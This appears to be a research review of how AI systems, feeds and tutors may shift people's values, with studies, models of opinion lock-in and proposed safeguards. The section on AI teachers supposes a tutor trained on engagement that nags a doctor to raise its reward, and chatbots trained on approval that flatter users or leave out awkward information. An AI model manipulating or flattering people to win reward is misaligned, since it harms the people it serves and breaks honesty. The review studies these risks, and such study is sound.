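The largest early experiments found no such change in political views. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some people's algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, which put the newest posts first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Other studies with Meta looked at content from like-minded sources and also found no effect on attitudes.

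Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off might not undo its earlier effects. Their own experiment, run without X's cooperation and published in *Nature*, tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to keep that setting for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three-quarters had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment, and the rest the chronological one.

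The table shows the effect of changing feeds, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that matter to Republicans, such as crime | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
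| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

All four changes after switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of those after switching it off were. The group that switched it off was about three times as large, so the experiment would probably have detected an equally large effect in the opposite direction. Neither switching it on nor switching it off significantly affected which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

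The accounts people followed help explain the difference. The algorithm showed more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations, and it promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones. Some people who had just switched to it began following conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues examined the chronological feeds that participants had, or would have had, at the end of the study. People who had switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in these feeds than people who had never switched. They would therefore have kept seeing such posts after returning to the chronological feed.

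Alternatively, people who choose a chronological feed may respond differently to political content. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other measured characteristics, but they could not rule out unmeasured ones, such as a desire for control. The effects also seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, so the algorithm may have strengthened views that these users were already inclined to accept.

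The question about priorities comes closest to measuring value weights, because people had to rank policy areas by importance. Someone who moved crime up the list might have begun to care more about safety relative to other goals, or might have read more posts about crime and concluded that it was rising. The researchers did not ask what people believed about the crime rate, so an information effect could account for the result.

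Experiments with more specific changes have affected people's feelings about political opponents. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, later published in *Science*), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 Americans before the 2024 election. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others for a week, while comparison groups kept their usual feeds.

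People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect with roughly three years of change in American public opinion, though both intervals include effects close to zero. Most participants noticed no change in their experience of the site. The posts also affected anger and sadness while people were scrolling, but not in the survey the next day. The researchers did not test whether the change in warmth lasted beyond that survey.

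On a site that resembled YouTube, by contrast, changing the recommendations had little effect on opinions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments on 8,883 people in total. In the first three, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more. After each video, the site recommended four others. Some people were shown two that agreed with the video they had just watched and two that disagreed, while others were shown three that agreed and one that disagreed.

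The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. They raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12. The few significant effects on opinions were shifts of 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, all in one of the three experiments. In the fourth experiment, the researchers chose the videos, and a sequence that became steadily more extreme had no more effect than one that did not.

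Almost 90% of the people in that last experiment said they had learned something new. In an exploratory analysis of the earlier experiments, the researchers found signs that the recommendations had affected how conservatives understood the minimum wage. People may therefore have learned new ways of thinking about an issue without immediately changing their position on it. Liu and colleagues say this could eventually lead to persuasion, but their experiments were too short to find out.

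### Why the results differ

The YouTube experiments had weak results partly because they were short. People watched for an average of 23 minutes, whereas the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues lasted seven weeks. But many experiments have changed opinions with videos or texts that take only a minute or two, so length can't be the whole explanation. The change in what people watched was also small. Over four choices, a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points amounts to between a quarter and a half of one video per person.

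Results also depend on which outcome is measured. Gauthier and colleagues found effects on opinions about current events but no effect on hostility towards the other party, whereas the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues changed that hostility within a week. The interventions also differed, since X's algorithm changed the whole mix of posts, including entertainment, while the browser extension targeted posts especially likely to make people hostile. In its announcement of the X study, the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues may shift more quickly than political identities, which could take much longer than a few weeks to change.

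Switching an algorithm off may also be a poor test of what it did when people first used it. People in the Meta experiments were already using the algorithm, and their feeds already reflected its suggestions. If they behaved like users of X, they would have kept following many of the same accounts and held on to some of the same opinions after it was switched off. Gauthier and colleagues note that experiments in which people left Facebook gave different results. Leaving in 2018 reduced political polarisation, and leaving during the 2020 election may have reduced support for Trump, although that result did not meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance.

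These experiments show that feeds can change some opinions, but not that an algorithm learned to change people because doing so was profitable. To test that, researchers would need to show that changed users became more profitable and that training favoured the posts that changed them. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on how much people used X, liked posts or shared them, and so found no evidence that making users more hostile was profitable. Gauthier and colleagues found that people used X more with the algorithm on, but the posts it selected were also more entertaining, which could explain the increase without any change in what users wanted.

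### AI teachers

An AI tutor could have the same incentive if its reward depended on the learner's reactions. Suppose a hospital's tutor earns a point whenever a junior doctor consults it, which she normally does 50 times a week. It then starts reminding her repeatedly of missed diagnoses. The reminders could all be true, like the writing assistant's suggestions, but they irritate her, and for the first two weeks she consults the tutor only 40 times a week. After that, she is more worried about missing a disease and consults it 60 times a week. The tutor loses 20 points in the first two weeks, regains them in the next two, and then earns ten extra points a week. Training would therefore discourage the reminders if it counted reward over only two weeks, but favour them if it counted reward over a year.

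Ordinary chatbots have a related incentive within a single answer, because developers often train them on people's judgments of finished answers. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the final reward objective, since the answer may already have influenced the person judging it. Training can therefore reward flattering the person, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward information. Training on separate answers creates less incentive to change a learner gradually over months, although a habit that wins approval in each answer could still have that effect.

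Many AI teachers would have no incentive to change people's preferences. If developers train a system on old medical records and never on doctors' reactions to it, the training doesn't reward it for changing a doctor's priorities. It could still teach her to treat at 5%, because that threshold is built into the cases it labels. Removing the incentive would prevent some value drift, but not the kind that comes from learning a skill.

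The effect sizes in these experiments are weak evidence about teaching. A feed mostly selects other people's posts, and its users can scroll past anything they dislike. A trainee studies the tutor's examples because she wants to change how she makes decisions, and she may have to pass an exam on those examples. This could make a tutor more influential than a feed. But her patients' results and her colleagues' objections could correct some of what she learns, while a person reading about a distant war has few ways to check a post.

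Switching an algorithm on can have a different effect from switching it off, which matters for how a hospital should test an AI tutor. Suppose the hospital withdraws the tutor from half of the doctors who have used it for two years, and a month later finds no difference in priorities between the two groups. The tutor may have had no effect, or both groups may still be using the threshold it taught them and the journals and tests it recommended. To tell these possibilities apart, the hospital would need to take doctors who had never used the tutor, randomly assign them to use it or go without, and measure their decisions before any of them began.

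## Telling value drift from legitimate learning

A trial like this could show that the tutor had changed doctors' priorities, but the hospital would still have to decide whether the change was objectionable. Education, argument and experience change people's values too, often for the better. A medical student who spends a month with dying patients may come to care more about comfort and less about a few extra weeks of life, and most people would call that part of her training. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) points out that societies also shape preferences on purpose, for instance through moral education and efforts to stop people smoking.

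The definition of value drift excludes changes that a person chose. But a doctor can choose to take a course without choosing every effect it has on her values, so the definition needs to specify what counts as choosing a change in values.

### Ammann's argument

Nora Ammann offers the beginnings of a way to tell value drift from legitimate learning in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of forum posts. She argues from three premises: human values are malleable, some changes in values are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems can affect how values change. She concludes that developers should avoid building AI that causes illegitimate changes or prevents legitimate ones.

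The evidence for the first premise is strong. Kanwal and Tran review studies in which people prioritized emotionally meaningful relationships more as they aged, and others in which choosing an option led people to value it more, mostly when their initial preference was weak. Technology can also raise questions that people's existing values do not settle. Nickel (2025), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, gives the example of mechanical ventilators, which forced doctors and families to decide when to end life support. He also describes the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's distinction between gaining or losing a value and "rescaling", in which some values rise or fall relative to others, as they do in a weight effect.

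Some apparent changes in values are probably information effects, in which people change only their views about how to serve their deeper values. For example, a doctor who starts to override patients' wishes may always have cared most about their welfare, and may now think that their wishes are a poor guide to it. One could argue that people's deepest values never change, but this is hard to test because almost any change can be redescribed as a new way of serving some deeper value.

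For the second premise, Ammann compares people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he goes to concerts and listens carefully until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, but only Elsa's change seems objectionable, so Ammann looks at the process rather than the result. The result would be hard to judge anyway, because a change in values also changes the standard for judging it. Her criterion is *self-determination*, the extent to which people direct the change themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it.

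A third person, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system keeps suggesting videos about it. Finley was free to stop watching, but did not set out to change and was using a system designed to make money. Ammann considers this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. She presents the criterion as a starting point and wants to test it against parenting and education.

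Small children who learn to share at nursery do not direct the process and cannot leave, so if legitimate learning required self-determination, much of moral education would be illegitimate. Self-determination also doesn't seem sufficient, at least if it only means being free to stop. A doctor who volunteers for AI training can quit at any time, but she has no reason to quit if she doesn't know that her priorities are changing.

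The third premise needs less argument, because an AI can influence which facts people see and which considerations they think about. The experiments on writing assistants and social media feeds support the premise for attitudes, but there is much less evidence for lasting changes in values.

### Three standards applied to one doctor

Suppose a psychiatrist must decide when to keep patients in hospital against their wishes because they might come to serious harm at home. Before a year of training with an AI, she detains patients whose risk is above 20%, and afterwards she detains those whose risk is above 10%. Her estimates of the risk and of what a hospital stay does for patients have not changed. By the threshold formula, she used to accept four needless detentions to protect one patient and now accepts nine, so patient autonomy counts for less in her decisions than it did.

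We could ask whether she would have agreed to this change beforehand. If she began the training determined to respect patients' wishes, and would have refused it had she known the outcome, that seems a good reason to object. But people often can't judge a value before they have had the experiences that lead to it. Perhaps she would have refused only because she had never met the family of a patient who went home too early. Strictly requiring her prior agreement would lock in her first opinions, and scoring an AI by a person's initial preferences can have the same effect.

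Asking beforehand can also let bad changes through. If she judges each step from where the last one left her, she might approve a move from 20% to 19%, then from 19% to 18%, and eventually reach 10% without ever having approved the whole change. It would help to ask her about the process as well as the result. Franklin and colleagues call wishes about how one's preferences should change *preference-change preferences*. She might say in advance that she was willing to learn from patients and colleagues, but not from a ratio that a software company had chosen without telling her.

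A person's approval afterwards may seem to show that she learned something, but the training may also have changed the standard by which she judges it. Elsa, for example, presumably approves of her love of jazz. Sharma and colleagues found that users were more likely than average to approve of conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. People do sometimes recognise the problem later. Some users who had sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives regretted it, and said things like "it wasn't me". But whether they recognise it may depend on when they are asked. Sharma and colleagues compare the problem to losing oneself in a relationship and realising it only years later.

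Regret is not decisive either. The psychiatrist might wish she had never learned how much some patients suffer in hospital, because knowing it makes her job harder, but it could still make her a better doctor. Reflective endorsement is only one of several conditions that Kanwal and Tran set. They also want preference changes to rest on sound knowledge and stay within limits on manipulation. A more demanding test of endorsement would be to tell the psychiatrist how the AI had set its threshold, let her hear the best case for the old one, and only then ask which she preferred.

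The last standard is whether the psychiatrist could have noticed the change and resisted it. This standard is the closest to Ammann's criterion, and it explains what is wrong with hidden influence. Franklin and colleagues cite Colburn's (2011) argument that unconscious changes in preferences undermine autonomy because people cannot correctly understand why they have their preferences. If the AI taught only cases and verdicts, the psychiatrist would probably attribute her new threshold to clinical experience.

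People absorb many good values without noticing. Someone might become more patient by working beside a patient colleague, and few people would object. Noticing an influence may not be enough to resist it, since warnings about biased autocomplete did not protect the people who used it. A student who had to match the AI's verdicts to pass a final exam could know exactly what was happening and still have little chance to resist.

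The last of these three standards is probably the most useful for judging an AI teacher, because it concerns features of the training that people can inspect and change, such as whether the lessons disclosed the threshold and whether students could disagree without failing. But it isn't enough on its own. A psychiatrist who knew about the threshold and was free to reject it, but adopted it out of laziness, would meet the standard, though a year earlier she might have been ashamed of adopting it that way.

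### When AI keeps values from changing

Ammann's second risk is that AI could prevent changes in values that people would have had good reason to make. A hospital that worried only about value drift might overlook this risk and try to stop its AI from influencing anyone's values. Ammann draws on John Stuart Mill's argument for liberty, which is that people have often been wrong about what is right, so they should protect their ability to change their minds. In the 1950s, for example, many doctors thought it kind to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. An AI trained on their decisions would have taught the next generation to do the same.

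Ammann also adapts the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value collapse*, in which a simple measure of something people care about narrows their attention until they stop noticing what it leaves out. Suppose a hospital judges psychiatrists by how many discharged patients come to harm. The psychiatrists will look harder for signs of danger, but the score leaves out how humiliating detention can be. A psychiatrist reading the files might find a patient's angry letter and wonder whether the score is missing something. If an AI selects the files by the score, she might never see the letter.

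*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies one way this could happen to a whole population. AI systems learn opinions from people and repeat them to other people, who may take them for independent evidence. The next version of the AI then learns from those people. The hypothesis is that this loop makes views less diverse and can eventually lock in false ones.

In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, people make their own imperfect measurements and combine them with the AI's latest estimate, which itself draws on the people's earlier estimates. Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI. A trust of 0.1 means treating the other's estimate as a tenth as precise as it claims to be. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will fail to converge on the truth if

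(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

and will reach it otherwise.

With 100 people and trust of 0.2 in both directions, the product is 4. Each round of the loop multiplies the weight of old opinions by four, while new measurements add a fixed amount of evidence. The group therefore becomes more and more confident in whatever it thought early on. With trust of 0.05, the product is 0.25, so old opinions fade and the measurements come to outweigh them.

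The result depends on nobody correcting for the double counting, and people in the model never talk to each other. Qiu and colleagues note that fact-checking, or AI abilities that do not come from human opinion, could counteract the loop, and that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. More importantly for values, the model assumes that there is a true number that people can measure. No measurement shows how much patient autonomy should count, so a group that adopts a priority by accident may have less to correct it with, though the theorem does not cover that case.

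The researchers also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played people with different opinions on topics from a Reddit forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that could see everyone's views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The simulation shows what one model does when researchers tell it to trust an authority, and real people may be more stubborn.

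In the third part of the study, Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 users and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how diverse they were, concentrating on the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. Over time, this diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The researchers also predicted that the trend would turn downwards whenever a version trained on newer human data replaced an old one. On their main measure, it did so all three times. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed the same way, but only two results were statistically significant.

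These data are only weak evidence that AI blocks changes in values. They show which subjects people raised with a chatbot, and someone who mentions fewer moral subjects may hold the same range of views as before. People might also have used each new version for different tasks. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and are not certain why the drops occurred. Direct evidence would require comparing users with similar people who did not use the AI, to see whether the non-users' values changed more.

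### An experiment that would answer the question

No published study appears to have tested whether people who learn a skill from an AI also take on its value weights. A proposal for one follows.

Two AI tutors teach trainee psychiatrists to recognise patients who might come to serious harm at home. Both use the same fictional cases and the same estimates of risk, so they are equally accurate. One recommends detention when the risk is above 10%, and the other when it is above 20%. Researchers choose both thresholds from the range experienced psychiatrists already use, and assign trainees to the tutors at random. A third group learns the same warning signs without any recommendations.

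Half of each tutor's trainees see its risk estimates, and the other half see only its verdicts. The difference between the halves would show how much of the tutor's influence came from trainees mistaking its caution for knowledge about the patients.

The trainees take several tests without the AI, both before and after the training. They estimate each new patient's risk and how much a stay in hospital would help or harm the patient. This would measure each trainee's own perception of risk, whereas Green and Chen had to take their estimates of perceived risk from different people. The trainees then decide what to do with patients after the researchers tell them each patient's risk, say 15%, and the likely results of detention. Finally, they make decisions in a field that neither tutor covered, such as whether to quarantine a traveller who may have an infection.

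The table shows how to read the main differences between the two tutors' groups.

| Estimates of risk and benefit | Decisions at a stated 15% risk | Decisions about quarantine | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differ | Same | Same | Information effect |
| Same | Differ | Same | A weight effect limited to this kind of patient |
| Same | Differ | Differ | A broader change in the weight given to autonomy |

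The second column has a weakness, because a trainee who has learned to be cautious may not believe the stated figure and may act as if the real risk were higher. The researchers should therefore ask each trainee at the end how much they believed the figure.

Such a study would also need many participants. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of the other would detain a patient with a 15% risk. If each trainee made a single decision, the study would need nearly 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need fewer if each trainee made several decisions.

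Stated values need a separate test, because people's decisions can differ from the priorities they state. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, show how easily the timing of such a test could mislead. In their preregistered experiment, 200 American adults gave advice on real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better job in another city when their partner wanted to stay. Before writing about one of these dilemmas, some participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while others read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers had told the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything.

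Immediately afterwards, the people who had talked to a chatbot gave personal goals such as achievement more priority over social ones such as caring for others. On a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 6, this shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points larger than in the group that read the text. The difference had almost disappeared after one more dilemma without AI, which took about six minutes. A study that tested people only at the end of a lesson could therefore mistake a temporary change in priorities for value drift.

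The results also depend on how values are scored. Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating to find out what matters most to them. On this relative score, concern for others fell after the conversations, but mainly because people had raised their ratings of other values. Their raw ratings of concern for others had barely changed. The psychiatry study should report both raw and relative scores, or it might conclude that trainees cared less about autonomy when they had only come to care more about safety.

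*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer-lasting effect. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. They then discussed some of the acts, for five minutes each, with a chatbot that the researchers had told to change their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. For other acts, people chatted about an unrelated topic instead, such as cats and dogs, and those ratings barely changed.

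The chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below, so ratings could have moved in the chatbot's direction through *regression to the mean*. Someone who usually thinks an act deserves a 6 but happens to answer 8 will probably give a lower answer next time, with or without a chatbot. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but choosing the direction of the argument at random would have avoided the problem. Randomly assigning people to the two tutors would also avoid it.

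Their participants also rated the same acts each time and never estimated any facts, so the study can't separate a change in values from a new interpretation of a particular act. Participants' views on how severely to punish people changed less consistently than their ratings of immorality. The study is still a good reason to repeat the psychiatry tests after two weeks, three months, and six months. Since answering questions about values can change people's later answers, some trainees in each group should take only the final tests.

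The tests should include decisions with real consequences, because people can be impressed by an AI without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to divide a £97 prize they might win in a lottery between themselves and a malaria charity. People who discussed it with ChatGPT gave the charity £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences were not statistically significant, although people found the AI's advice much more convincing than the human advice. Researchers could not let trainees detain real patients for a study, but they could use real money in some tests. For example, trainees could divide a donation between a charity that defends patients' rights and one that works to prevent harm.

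The same experiment shows why researchers should check what each tutor teaches. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it adapted to the other person, and the amounts it suggested averaged only about £37. A tutor that talks with its students might soften its threshold in the same way. If both tutors drifted towards what their trainees already thought, the groups would end up alike, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that learners do not absorb an AI's weights.

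Even a lasting difference between the groups would not show whether the trainees had chosen their new priorities. After the last test, the researchers could reveal both thresholds, explain the case for each, ask the trainees how many needless detentions they would accept to protect one patient, and then give them new cases. Trainees who said four, which implies a 20% threshold, but still detained patients at a 10% risk would be the clearest examples of value drift. For those who said nine, which matches the 10% threshold, it would help to know what they had said before the training about how they were willing to be changed.

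## Safeguards and the evidence for them

As a safeguard, a hospital could reveal the tutors' thresholds on the first day of training. Other safeguards would change what people do before they read an AI's advice, what developers allow a system to do, or how institutions check on their staff. Researchers have tested a few of these against automation bias and heavy reliance on AI, but nobody appears to have tested whether any of these safeguards prevents a lasting change in how people weigh values.

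### Changing how an AI teaches

An AI tutor could present facts separately from value judgments. Instead of labelling a patient "needs treatment", it could say that the patient has a 10% chance of disease, then ask the trainee how many healthy people she would treat unnecessarily to treat one sick person. She would then see that her own answer determines the decision. An answer of four implies a treatment threshold of 20%, so she should leave this patient untreated, while an answer of nineteen implies a threshold of 5%, so she should treat.

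This proposal is untested and might not be enough, because people in Green and Chen's experiment seemed to weigh risk differently after seeing a score with no recommendation. A tutor that gave the chance of disease as a number but described side effects only in words might have a similar effect, so it should probably give numbers for both. The method would also take longer and need accurate probabilities. Most of the language models Yamin and colleagues tested gave poorly calibrated probabilities, and a trainee who applied a carefully chosen ratio to them would still treat the wrong patients.

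A tutor could also state the objective behind each concept it teaches. A lesson on "high-risk" defendants, for example, could begin by explaining that the system counts a missed hearing as four times as bad as a detention and gives no weight to violence. A judge who cared mainly about violence would then know not to rely on the label. There is a small precedent in chess, where a grandmaster could reject one of AlphaZero's moves because he knew what the program was designed to achieve.

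Developers can easily state how much weight a system gives to different considerations if they chose the weights themselves. A language model's weights may not be written down anywhere, and the model's own account of them may be wrong. Developers would then have to estimate the weights from the model's decisions, as researchers have done for medical dilemmas, and repeat the work whenever they updated the model. An inaccurate statement could be worse than none if it made learners less watchful.

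The third proposal is to teach the same case from systems with different objectives. A trainee might see two systems put a patient's chance of disease at 10% but only one recommend treatment. She would be unlikely to mistake that difference for medical knowledge. The tutor would have to choose such cases on purpose. If patients' risks were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, systems with treatment thresholds of 5% and 20% would make different recommendations for only 15 in every 100 patients.

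Nobody seems to have tested this with AI tutors either. The nearest evidence is the over-imitation experiment in which children became more selective about whom they copied once they knew a task had more than one solution. Several commercial models might not differ enough, because models often agree with one another more than professionals do. Developers may therefore need to build in different weights deliberately. Their choice of weights could still influence the trainee. A trainee who saw thresholds of 5% and 10%, for example, might settle on something in between and never consider 20%.

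### Telling users about an AI's values

The closest test of disclosure concerns writing rather than professional training. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short pieces with autocomplete from GPT-4o. The topics included a favourite food, a festival and a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants first saw a bar chart of the AI's supposed values, including ratings of the importance of family, work and religion. The researchers made the chart by asking GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, at least ten times each.

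The researchers measured *reliance*, the share of the finished text that came from the AI. Average reliance was about 20% lower in the three groups that saw the chart than in the group that did not. The difference was significant only for the group that saw the chart before answering any questions about their own values. The AI supplied 23.8% of that group's text, compared with 36.4% for people who saw no chart. Indian participants relied on the AI more than Americans to begin with, but average reliance fell in both countries.

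Even this result is uncertain. The significance test treated each person's two pieces of writing as independent, although someone who relied heavily on the AI for one would probably do so for the other. The researchers had also expected the chart to work best when it showed people's own values beside the AI's, but that version had no significant effect. They suggest the comparison may have made the AI seem more like a person, or the bar chart may have made people's values look too simple.

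It is also unclear why the chart worked. The researchers checked the autocomplete suggestions against the values in the chart and found that most suggestions were neutral, so people can't have been rejecting only those that expressed values they disliked. The chart may have made them more wary of the AI in general, or reminded them that they had stories of their own to tell. Their essays did become less alike, and more of the essays included personal details.

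This result does not necessarily conflict with the biased autocomplete experiments, in which warnings failed to protect people's opinions, because the studies measured different things. Gao and colleagues measured how much of the AI's text people used, not whether it changed their values. In the autocomplete experiments, opinions shifted even among people who accepted no suggestions. A warning could therefore lead people to write more of their own words without stopping the suggestions from influencing what they thought about. The topics also differed, and most people know more about their favourite food than any AI does but may have no settled argument about fracking.

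In a hospital, then, a drop in doctors' use of an AI's suggestions would be poor evidence that a disclosure had worked, because a doctor could write all her own notes and still adopt the AI's threshold for treatment.

### Making people think first

Some safeguards require people to think about a decision before they can use an AI's advice. Psychologists call them *cognitive forcing functions*, and doctors have long used versions such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

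One design made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, then let them change their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they asked. For comparison, some people saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation, and others had no AI. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient in meals where the AI was wrong.

| Design | Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | Chose the right ingredient |
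|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Designs that encouraged thinking first | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The designs helped, but people still did much worse on these meals than they would have without the AI. When the researchers looked at the whole decision, including the replacement, reliance on wrong suggestions fell only slightly, from 30% to 26%, and the change was not significant. People also found the think-first designs more complex. The designs seemed most helpful to people who enjoy demanding mental work, so a hospital that relied on them might give the least help to the staff most inclined to accept the AI's advice.

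Later results are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a deliberate error. Before the review, some people identified the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither. People who only identified assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who only considered changes missed the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but no group differed significantly from the people who did neither.

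Ghosh and colleagues conclude that looking for assumptions works best. But when they adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who had done that exercise had lower odds of judging the work correctly than people who had done neither exercise. The two analyses give opposite results, so the experiment gives little support to either exercise. Participants found the "what if" exercise more helpful, although it had the worst results, which is a reason not to choose a safeguard based on which one users prefer.

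*Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites studies in which forcing functions made automation bias worse. It also mentions alert fatigue among doctors. A doctor who has to click through the same question before every prescription may stop reading it. The order of work may also matter less when the advice is good. In a trial of 70 clinicians, AI helped in either order (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*).

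These experiments all concern mistakes people make while using the AI. They do not show that thinking first protects people from learning an AI's habits, and in Glickman and Sharot's study of faces, people who answered first still picked up the network's bias. A more promising use of thinking first, also untested, might be to have trainees write down how they weigh harms against benefits before they start using the AI, then reread it every few months. This would not stop their priorities from changing, but it would give them a record to compare with their later decisions.

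### Limiting how far an AI can change someone

Developers could also build a limit into the system itself. Kanwal and Tran propose one that compares a person's preferences after using an AI with what they would have been under a *baseline*, such as no AI or a human teacher. If θₜ stands for the person's preferences at time t, π for the AI's way of acting and π₀ for the baseline, the gap at time t is

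Δₜ = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]).

E is the expected value, or average, and d is a measure of distance. The AI may act in a given way only if the gaps add up to no more than a budget B, and no single gap is larger than a maximum δ:

Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ for every t.

In a hypothetical example, a doctor's treatment threshold is 20% when she starts using an AI tutor, then 17% after four months, 14% after eight and 12% after twelve. The gap is the difference in percentage points between her threshold and the baseline, with a budget of 15 and a maximum gap of 7. The table shows how the tutor does against three possible baselines.

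| Baseline | Threshold at 4, 8 and 12 months | Gaps | Total | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20%, 20%, 20% | 3, 6, 8 | 17 | No |
| A human tutor | 19%, 18%, 18% | 2, 4, 6 | 12 | Yes |
| A more cautious human tutor | 17%, 15%, 13% | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | Yes |

The AI and the doctor are the same in every row, so whether the AI passes depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline may be no intervention in some settings and a human tutor in others, particularly education. But human tutors have priorities too, and a hospital could make almost any AI pass by comparing it with a tutor who shared the AI's views.

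The formula has two further weaknesses. The maximum gap is meant to limit the speed of change, but it measures the person's distance from the baseline, not how far she has moved since the last check. If, in the first four months, a tutor lowered her threshold to five points below what it would have been without training, and kept it there, the gaps would be 5, 5 and 5, and the tutor would pass. Averages can also hide large effects. If an AI was equally likely to move a doctor's threshold to 10% or 30%, the average would still be 20% and the gap would be zero.

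Nobody can observe preferences directly, so developers would need a way to estimate them. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing what people would do in a fixed situation. For doctors, this could mean written cases with stated probabilities, so that a change in their beliefs about patients is not mistaken for a change in their priorities. The baseline also describes something that did not happen, so estimating it would usually require a comparison group. The limit has so far been proposed only in theory.

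### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies publish rules about how their assistants may influence people. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to protect users' ability to reason for themselves. Claude should offer balanced views where relevant, be wary of promoting its own, and encourage independent thinking. It may still let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection, so it doesn't need to teach programming to someone who only wants working code. Anthropic also treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong.

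The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put more emphasis on the assistant's purpose. The assistant must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by manipulating them, hiding relevant facts or selectively emphasising views. By default, it should take an objective point of view and help users reach their own conclusions.

The rule about selective emphasis could apply to a writing assistant that keeps mentioning missed diagnoses and never mentions side effects. Neither document deals as clearly with a treatment threshold that a model has picked up from its training data. The model would have no agenda, and it might disclose the threshold if it could detect it. The rules also describe what the companies want, which is not evidence of how their models behave. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude often gave users a moral verdict instead of helping them work out what they valued,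 but those conversations took place before Anthropic published the constitution, so they don't show whether it has changed Claude's behavior.

### Labels, audits and comparison groups

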